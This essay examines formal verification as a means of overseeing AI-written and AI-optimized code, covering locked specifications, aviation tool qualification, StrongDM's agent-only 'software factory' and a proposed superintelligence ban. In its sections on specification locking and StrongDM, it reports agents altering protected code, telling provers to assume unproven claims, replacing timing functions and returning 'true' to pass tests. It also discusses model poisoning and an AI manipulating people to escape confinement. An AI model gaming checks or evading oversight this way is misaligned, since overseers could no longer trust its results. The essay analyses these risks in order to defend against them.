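Some engineers who work with proof assistants warn that people put too much trust in the word "verified". A proof can be valid, they argue, and still establish something other than what its readers believe. A poorly chosen definition can make a theorem almost empty. For example, a theorem that a translated program matches the original whenever it finishes does not cover a program that runs forever. An agent may also find the real code too complicated, write a simpler version and prove that correct, even though the bug was in the complicated part. A theorem that also covers the compiler, the processor and the network is so long that reviewing it is as hard as reviewing code. The engineers also expect AIs to exploit convenient axioms and flaws in the prover.

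Defenders reply that proof assistants are still much harder to fool than any other kind of check, and that their developers can fix the flaws. Writing the program directly in Lean removes the need to translate it. People can also write the main theorem themselves, with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in it are their own honest mistakes.

The reply mostly answers the worry about provers. It answers the worry about misleading definitions less well, since someone who writes the theorem by hand may still use a definition that an AI supplied. The two sides differ less than they seem to, because the critics also want AI-written proofs, and many of them think finding out what people want is the hardest part of the work.

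### Optimizations that need a different specification

Even a good specification comes under pressure once an AI starts to optimize, because the fastest program is often one that does slightly less. An agent might propose changes like these:

| Proposed change | Current rule | Rule it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 | The sum is within 0.001 percent of the exact value | The sum is within 1 percent |
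| Estimate the best delivery route | The route is the shortest possible | The route is at most 5 percent longer than the shortest |
| Drop the code for leap days | The result is right for every date | The result is right for every date except 29 February |

Any of these changes could be worthwhile. The shortest route may take an hour to compute, and a van driver may not mind two extra kilometres. But each one alters what the program is required to do, so under the division of labour in this field the agent may suggest it but not make it. Nobody had asked for such a change in the GPU kernels that did 32-bit work in 16 bits.

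A machine can help to recognize them. Let P be the condition that inputs must meet and Q the required relation between input and output, and let P′ and Q′ be their proposed replacements. Nobody loses a promise if

P implies P′, and, whenever P holds, Q′ implies Q.

The new specification is then at least as strict as the old one, because it covers every input the old one covers and requires at least as much for each. Excluding 29 February violates the first condition, while the looser sum and the longer route violate the second. If a solver cannot prove both conditions, a person should decide.

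A useful request to change the specification would show the person the old and new formulas, an input for which the new rule allows a different output, the output under each rule, and the measured gain. For example, a route with 30 stops might be 42 kilometres long instead of 40, but take one second to compute instead of an hour. A manager at the delivery company can judge whether that trade-off is acceptable without knowing any logic.

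Small concessions add up. If an agent asks ten times for permission to make routes 1 percent longer than the current rule allows, each request looks harmless, but granting all ten allows routes about 10 percent longer than the original rule did (1.01^10 ≈ 1.105). Reviewers should therefore compare each proposal with the original specification as well as the latest one.

### Keeping the specification out of the agent's reach

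Such requests are only useful if the agent can't change the file itself. Models do alter things they are supposed to leave alone. *DafnyPro* (2026) deals with models that should only add proof hints to a finished program. They usually write out the whole program again and may change its logic, such as the starting value of a variable. In the SPARK project, an agent told the prover to assume what it could not prove. In NVIDIA's kernel benchmark, 134 submissions replaced the timing functions. Some of these changes may be accidental, but a check has to catch them either way.

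*DafnyPro* removes the added hints and confirms that what remains is identical to the original program. In the training environment of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model must return the specification unchanged, and an automatic comparison catches any clause it has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. A separate check looks for commands that make the verifier accept a statement without proof. *AxDafny* (2026) takes similar precautions. Silva and colleagues allow changes only in marked regions and require every other byte to stay the same.

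A lock on the specification must also cover every definition the specification depends on, the tests, and the script that runs the check. Otherwise, if the specification uses the word "Sorted" and another file defines that word, an agent could redefine "Sorted" as "true" without touching the specification. The safest arrangement is to keep approved copies where the agent can't write, and to run the check with those copies instead of the ones the agent submits.

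An agent can also meet an unchanged specification in a way that defeats its purpose. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent formalizes a set of eligibility rules and another implements them independently, so that agreement counts as evidence. The second agent could pass verification by calling the first agent's formula. The researchers search for such calls and do not count them as agreement.

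Ordinary software tools already support most of what is needed to change a specification. A version-control system can let an agent propose a change to a protected file but require a named person to approve it, preferably someone whose performance isn't judged by the speedup. The system also keeps every earlier version, with its date and approver. If each compiled program carries the identifier of the specification it was checked against, people can later find out which guarantees applied. When a driver complains in June that the routes have become longer, the company can look up when the 5 percent rule took effect, who approved it and what the request said.

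## Does fixing the function preserve human oversight?

If a company locks its specifications and logs who approved each change, people stay in charge of what its programs must do. Supporters of formal methods think such control can do much to make powerful AI safe to use. Critics reply that the most important decisions never get into a specification.

### Checking the proof instead of trusting the model

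Tegmark (2025), in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a specification that a person wrote. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. The program and the proof may both be too long to read, but Tegmark says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check the proof.

The AI's success rate at proving human-written programs correct rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year. When it also had to write the program, it succeeded in 82 percent of cases with Dafny, 44 percent with Rust and 27 percent with Lean. These figures are a year old, and newer systems presumably do better.

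De Moura, Lean's creator, also worries about sabotage. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, he points out that an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or takes over the service that runs it, could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes. Such an attacker can study the test suite and create flaws that the tests will miss. A specification written independently of the AI is a better defence than tests, since the attacker would also have to get a false proof past the checker. De Moura adds that the company that supplies the AI should not also supply the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

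*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* uses its title as the name for all such schemes and claims they have two advantages over other approaches to AI safety. The check does not depend on which model wrote the code, and it is as reliable as the formal method it uses, so nobody has to estimate from samples how often a model misbehaves. A company could therefore switch to a stronger model without having to justify trusting it. However, a stronger model would also be better at finding faults in the checker, like the one in Lean's kernel that became known in July 2026. The paper lists this danger among the programme's weaknesses.

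### What a proof leaves out of the world

Critics object that people cannot write a specification for much of what they want from AI. They can formally specify how a list should be sorted, for example, but not what it means to teach a child algebra well. A developer could require a tutoring program to mark answers correctly and never repeat an exercise, but a program could do both and still teach badly. If an AI searched hard for a program that met these rules using the fewest resources, it would have no reason to include anything else that good teaching requires.

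Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) presses a related objection, that proofs are about symbols and the dangers are in the physical world. Take an insulin pump that computes the dose in units as

(reading − target) / sensitivity.

If the reading is 12, the target 6 and the sensitivity 2, the insulin pump delivers (12 − 6) / 2 = 3 units. A proof can guarantee that the program always computes this formula. But if the sensor is faulty and shows 12 when the patient's blood sugar is really 6, the pump delivers 3 units to someone who needs none, and the proof is still valid. A proof that the patient stays safe would need a mathematical model of the sensor, the pump and the patient's body, and someone would have to show that the model is accurate. Dickson thinks this isn't achievable for the AI threats people worry about most.

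The objection is strongest against proposals to prove that an AI's effects on the world are safe, and weaker against letting an AI optimize a program that people already use. If engineers have tested the old pump software for years and an AI supplies a faster version with the same outputs, the new version handles a faulty sensor exactly as the old one did. The proof doesn't need to cover the effects on patients, because people already settled on the formula by other means. If the extra speed leads the manufacturer to put the software in a new device, the old experience may not apply.

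Supporters concede much of this. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* admits that specifications are extremely difficult to write, even for experts, and that the approach probably depends on better tools for writing them. A commenter replied, and the essay's author agreed, that better tools would only move the difficulty, because a machine can check whether the program follows from the specification, but no check within the formal system can settle whether the specification matches the world.

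The essay also describes a weakness that no specification tool would remove. If people confine a superintelligent AI that wants to escape, and they see no way for it to act on the world, it will probably act through them. Its programs could meet every specification and still carry a message that manipulates whoever reads the output. Many people who want proofs for AI security therefore treat them as one layer of protection among several. They would first use proofs to harden the software that contains an AI or guards a power grid, where a precise specification is at least conceivable.

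Another commenter asked whether this research might backfire by making AI agents better programmers, including agents with bad aims. The author shared the concern but expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years anyway. On that assumption, work on formal methods would add little to the danger and might provide some control. The argument is weaker if AI's progress in programming depends partly on training on proofs.

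### How aviation decides what people must check

Engineers have faced a practical version of this dispute for decades, since aircraft software also passes through tools that nobody fully trusts. Developers usually satisfy aviation regulators that such software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that the US organization RTCA published in 2011. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety).

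Under the standard, a compiler is acceptable for a program if engineers successfully verify the finished program, even without a proof that the compiler is correct. At level A, they must also measure how much of the program their tests exercise, which they often do on the source code. If the compiler has generated code that they cannot trace directly to a source statement, they must verify that code separately. Suppose a line of source code reads one element of a list, and the compiler adds a check that stops the program if the position is outside the list. Tests that use only valid positions execute the source line but not the branch that stops the program, so without separate verification that branch might run for the first time in flight.

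A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool, which means showing that people can rely on it for a particular purpose. A tool needs no qualification if engineers verify its output in all the ways DO-178C requires anyway. If they drop or reduce any of that work because of the tool, it needs one of five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. DO-178C assigns the level according to what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous the aircraft software is:

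| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool that could insert an error | Checker whose result also justifies skipping other work | Checker that replaces only its own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Neither standard was written with language models in mind, but we can infer what they would require of an AI that speeds up a level A autopilot. If engineers review and test the new source code as they would a colleague's, the AI needs no qualification, but people have to read the implementation again. If the AI instead rearranges the compiled instructions, engineers must separately verify whatever they can no longer trace to the source, which could be most of the program after heavy optimization.

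If nobody verifies the output, the AI itself must be qualified to TQL-1. Its developer would have to write detailed requirements for the tool, show how each part meets them, and test it about as rigorously as the autopilot. Nobody knows how to do this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no one chose individually.

Qualifying an equivalence checker is far more realistic. A checker cannot put an error into the autopilot, although it can miss one. It would need TQL-5 if it replaced only the comparison engineers would otherwise make, and TQL-4 if they also relied on it to skip something else, such as part of the testing. The DO-333 supplement already allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests, though engineers must still test the software on the real hardware. Aviation rules could therefore accommodate de Moura's arrangement, with the AI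 outside the trusted base and a qualified checker inside it, but the engineers would have to justify every check they left out.

How much code people must review also depends on how dangerous a failure would be. DO-178C does not require source code review for level D software, whose failure would be a minor problem.

### A company where nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who may use a company's computer systems, has gone much further with fewer guarantees. In February 2026, three of its engineers described a "software factory" whose rules forbid people to write or review code. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, explains how it works. People write specifications, along with scenarios that describe step by step how a customer would use the product. AI agents write the code without seeing the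 scenarios, and other AI systems judge how often the result would satisfy a real user.

The scenarios have to run in a realistic environment, so the team built replicas of six services that its product works with, including Slack and Google Drive. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas without paying for the real services or risking damage to them. Building such replicas used to be too expensive to consider. The team hid the scenarios after agents passed earlier tests by writing code that simply returned "true".

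People at StrongDM still decide what the software is for, as they do in vericoding. But their check is weaker, because the scenarios are only a sample and an AI judge can be wrong. Stanford Law School adds that similar models write and judge the code, so they may miss the same errors. A satisfaction score can also hide the failures that matter most in security software. A program that decides correctly in 999 of 1,000 scenarios scores 99.9 percent, even if in the remaining one it lets a dismissed employee log in.

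If such a fault harmed a customer, it would be hard to decide who was responsible, because no person had looked at the code. According to the commentary, AI-built products carry almost the same liability disclaimers as software that people wrote and reviewed, and no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. A customer told that the software had passed could not tell whether that was good enough. A theorem would at least give the customer a definite claim to examine, such as "no account can open a session after its removal", and a list of the proof's assumptions.

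None of this shows that StrongDM's software is worse than its competitors'. People who review code miss faults too. De Moura cites Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private data of millions of users and went unnoticed through two years of human review. But a company that drops human review without a sound check to replace it relies on the quality of its tests, and tests miss many faults when an optimizer has been working to pass them.

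### Repairing and explaining code that nobody wrote

Even if all five premises hold and an AI's faster program provably does what people asked for, they may still need to understand it later. Stanford Law School warns that when a software factory's product fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because people stopped reading code years earlier. De Moura shares part of the worry, writing that engineers stop understanding what their systems do, but he also expects formal specifications to make failures easier to trace. If a program provably meets its specification under stated assumptions, a wrong output means that the specification was wrong or an assumption failed, and engineers can check each one.

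This works for wrong outputs but helps less with faults the specification doesn't cover. For example, a provably correct booking system might become very slow every afternoon. Its outputs are right, no assumption of the proof has failed, and the specification does not mention speed. To find out what the program spends its time on, somebody has to read the implementation or ask an AI to explain it. As the Mandelbrot example showed, a model's explanation can sound convincing but be wrong about a crucial step.

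Oversight is easier when AI optimizes a program than when it writes one from scratch, because the old program still exists. If the help desk's new sorting routine goes wrong, engineers can put the old insertion sort back while they investigate. They can also use the old program to explain an output, since both versions give the same one. A person who wants to know why Bob's ticket came first can follow the slow routine step by step. StrongDM's agents write new products, which may have no such readable version.

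The old version is only useful as a fallback if it can still do the job. If a company has bought servers on the assumption that its software runs ten times as fast, going back to the old program may bring the service down. The counterintuitive circuit in Google's next chips is a harder case than software, because an engineer cannot swap a circuit back once it is in silicon. People could keep a tested fallback and run it regularly under real load, but that would use up some of the optimization's savings.

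An optimizer can produce readable code. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning work to the machines in Google's data centres. The rule is code that people can read, which Google DeepMind considers an advantage because engineers can predict what it will do and debug it. Where a readable version is nearly as fast as the best one, a company could reasonably give up the last few percent of speed. Equivalence checkers don't test for readability, so the people who run the search have to ask for it.

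Skills are harder to keep. Engineers learn what a specification should cover partly by seeing implementations go wrong. Someone who has never debugged a sort may not think to specify how to order ties, and someone who has never looked at compiled code is unlikely to think of timing leaks. If people stop reading implementations altogether, they may in time get worse at writing specifications, the part of the work they still do. This is speculative because the practice is too new for anyone to have measured the effect.

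### A neural network has no complete specification

All the methods so far need a reference: a formula, a standard or an existing program. A trained neural network can serve as its own reference. With weights w, it computes a function f_w, and an engineer who replaces one of its kernels wants the new system to compute f_w too. If the kernel multiplies matrices, the engineer can check it against the exact definition of matrix multiplication.

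But f_w is only what the network computes after training, which may not be what people wanted. Developers train networks for tasks like answering medical questions accurately or recognizing cats in photos because they can't write down a complete formula for them. An implementation equivalent to f_w preserves the network's mistakes along with its abilities, so if the network gives dangerous advice about medicines, the optimized version gives the same advice faster.

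Even holding f_w fixed is difficult in practice, because faster kernels round differently. Suppose a language model scores "safe" at 5.0001 and "unsafe" at 5.0000, and always picks the word with the higher score. A rounding error of 0.0002 in one score can reverse the choice. The model then continues from a different word, so the rest of its text may soon have nothing in common with the original. A small tolerance on each number therefore doesn't limit how far the answers can differ.

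Direct proofs about trained networks exist only for small networks or narrow properties, since the work grows steeply with size. People can instead specify a few limits and enforce them with ordinary code around the network. If a network steers a car by proposing an angle y, a verified program can pass on

max(−30, min(30, y)).

The wheels will then never receive a command beyond 30 degrees, whatever the network outputs and whoever trained it. This guarantee does not ensure that the car turns left when the road does.

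Tegmark would avoid the problem by not deploying the most powerful networks. People would use a network to discover an algorithm, have it write the algorithm as ordinary code, and run only the code, accompanied by a proof. If a scientist worked out a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, Tegmark says, we would ask for the program and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls. People can turn a modest part of what they know into software and cats can turn none of it, and Tegmark conjectures that the share of its knowledge a network can export this way also grows with its intelligence.

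Liu's search for Shellsort gaps already works like this on a small scale, since anyone can use the resulting gaps without the neural network that guided the search. AlphaEvolve likewise produces a program or a circuit that runs without a language model. These successes all involve tasks with a clear specification or at least a reliable score. A network that recognizes cats might manage to export its knowledge as a million lines of code, but people would still have no formula to check the code against. Tegmark's conjecture about how much a network can export doesn't address how much people can specify.

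### Faster AI without any change of function

An AI can speed up AI development without changing any specification that people approved, because faster kernels and more efficient chips make the next AI model cheaper to train.

Google DeepMind reported several such gains from AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Over more than a year, the rule for assigning work in data centres had recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. This made the kernel for that multiplication 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, which carries out the attention step in language models, by up to 32.5 percent.

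The difference between 23 percent and 1 percent comes from how little of the training the kernel accounts for. If a part takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

f × (1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, f is about 0.053, so the kernel took up only about 5 percent of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve would need 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the training time.

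The time engineers save may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A year later, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. If each improvement takes so much less work, developers can attempt many that were not worth an expert's time before. These are the company's own figures, chosen to present its system well, and they do not measure how much sooner any AI model appeared.

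Some reported gains also involve changes to the function itself. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality improved. A better model gives different outputs, so the AI must have changed more than the implementation.

Faster implementations can weaken oversight without anyone having to approve anything new, so the effect is easy to overlook. For example, a laboratory might train 100 experimental models a month and have enough staff to examine 20 of them closely. If faster kernels let it train 125 models on the same machines and it hires no one new, the share the staff can examine falls from 20 to 16 percent. This can happen even if each kernel is provably correct and the people who approved its specification did their job properly, because they had no say in how many models the laboratory would train with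 it.

The overall effect of AI on AI research could already be large. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This use includes designing experiments and writing new training methods, so function-preserving optimization accounts for only part of the acceleration, perhaps a small part.

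### Would a ban on self-improving AI cover optimization?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly by ability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

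Beyond superintelligence itself, the bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. The first, as quoted by Reason in an article opposing the bill, is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which usually means AI that designs better AI, once and doesn't define it.

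The quoted clause depends on what a system can do. It does not distinguish an AI that designs a new model from one that makes an existing kernel faster. A saving of 1 percent in training time would hardly count as greatly accelerating research. But Reason argues that "greatly" does not apply to "automate", and AlphaEvolve has automated work on kernels that used to take experts weeks. The new agency or a court would then have to decide whether kernel tuning is part of "research and development".

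Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes another of the characteristics as an AI system's capacity to modify its own functions. As compiler engineers use the word, a system that rewrites one of its kernels without changing the results has not modified any function, but in everyday language "functions" might well include the code. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement.

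A narrower law could exempt changes that come with a proof of equivalence, which regulators could check by machine. That would suit people who mainly fear an AI altering its own goals or abilities unseen. Those who fear that AI is advancing too fast for people to keep up would see the exemption as a loophole, since every exempt change could make the next model arrive sooner.
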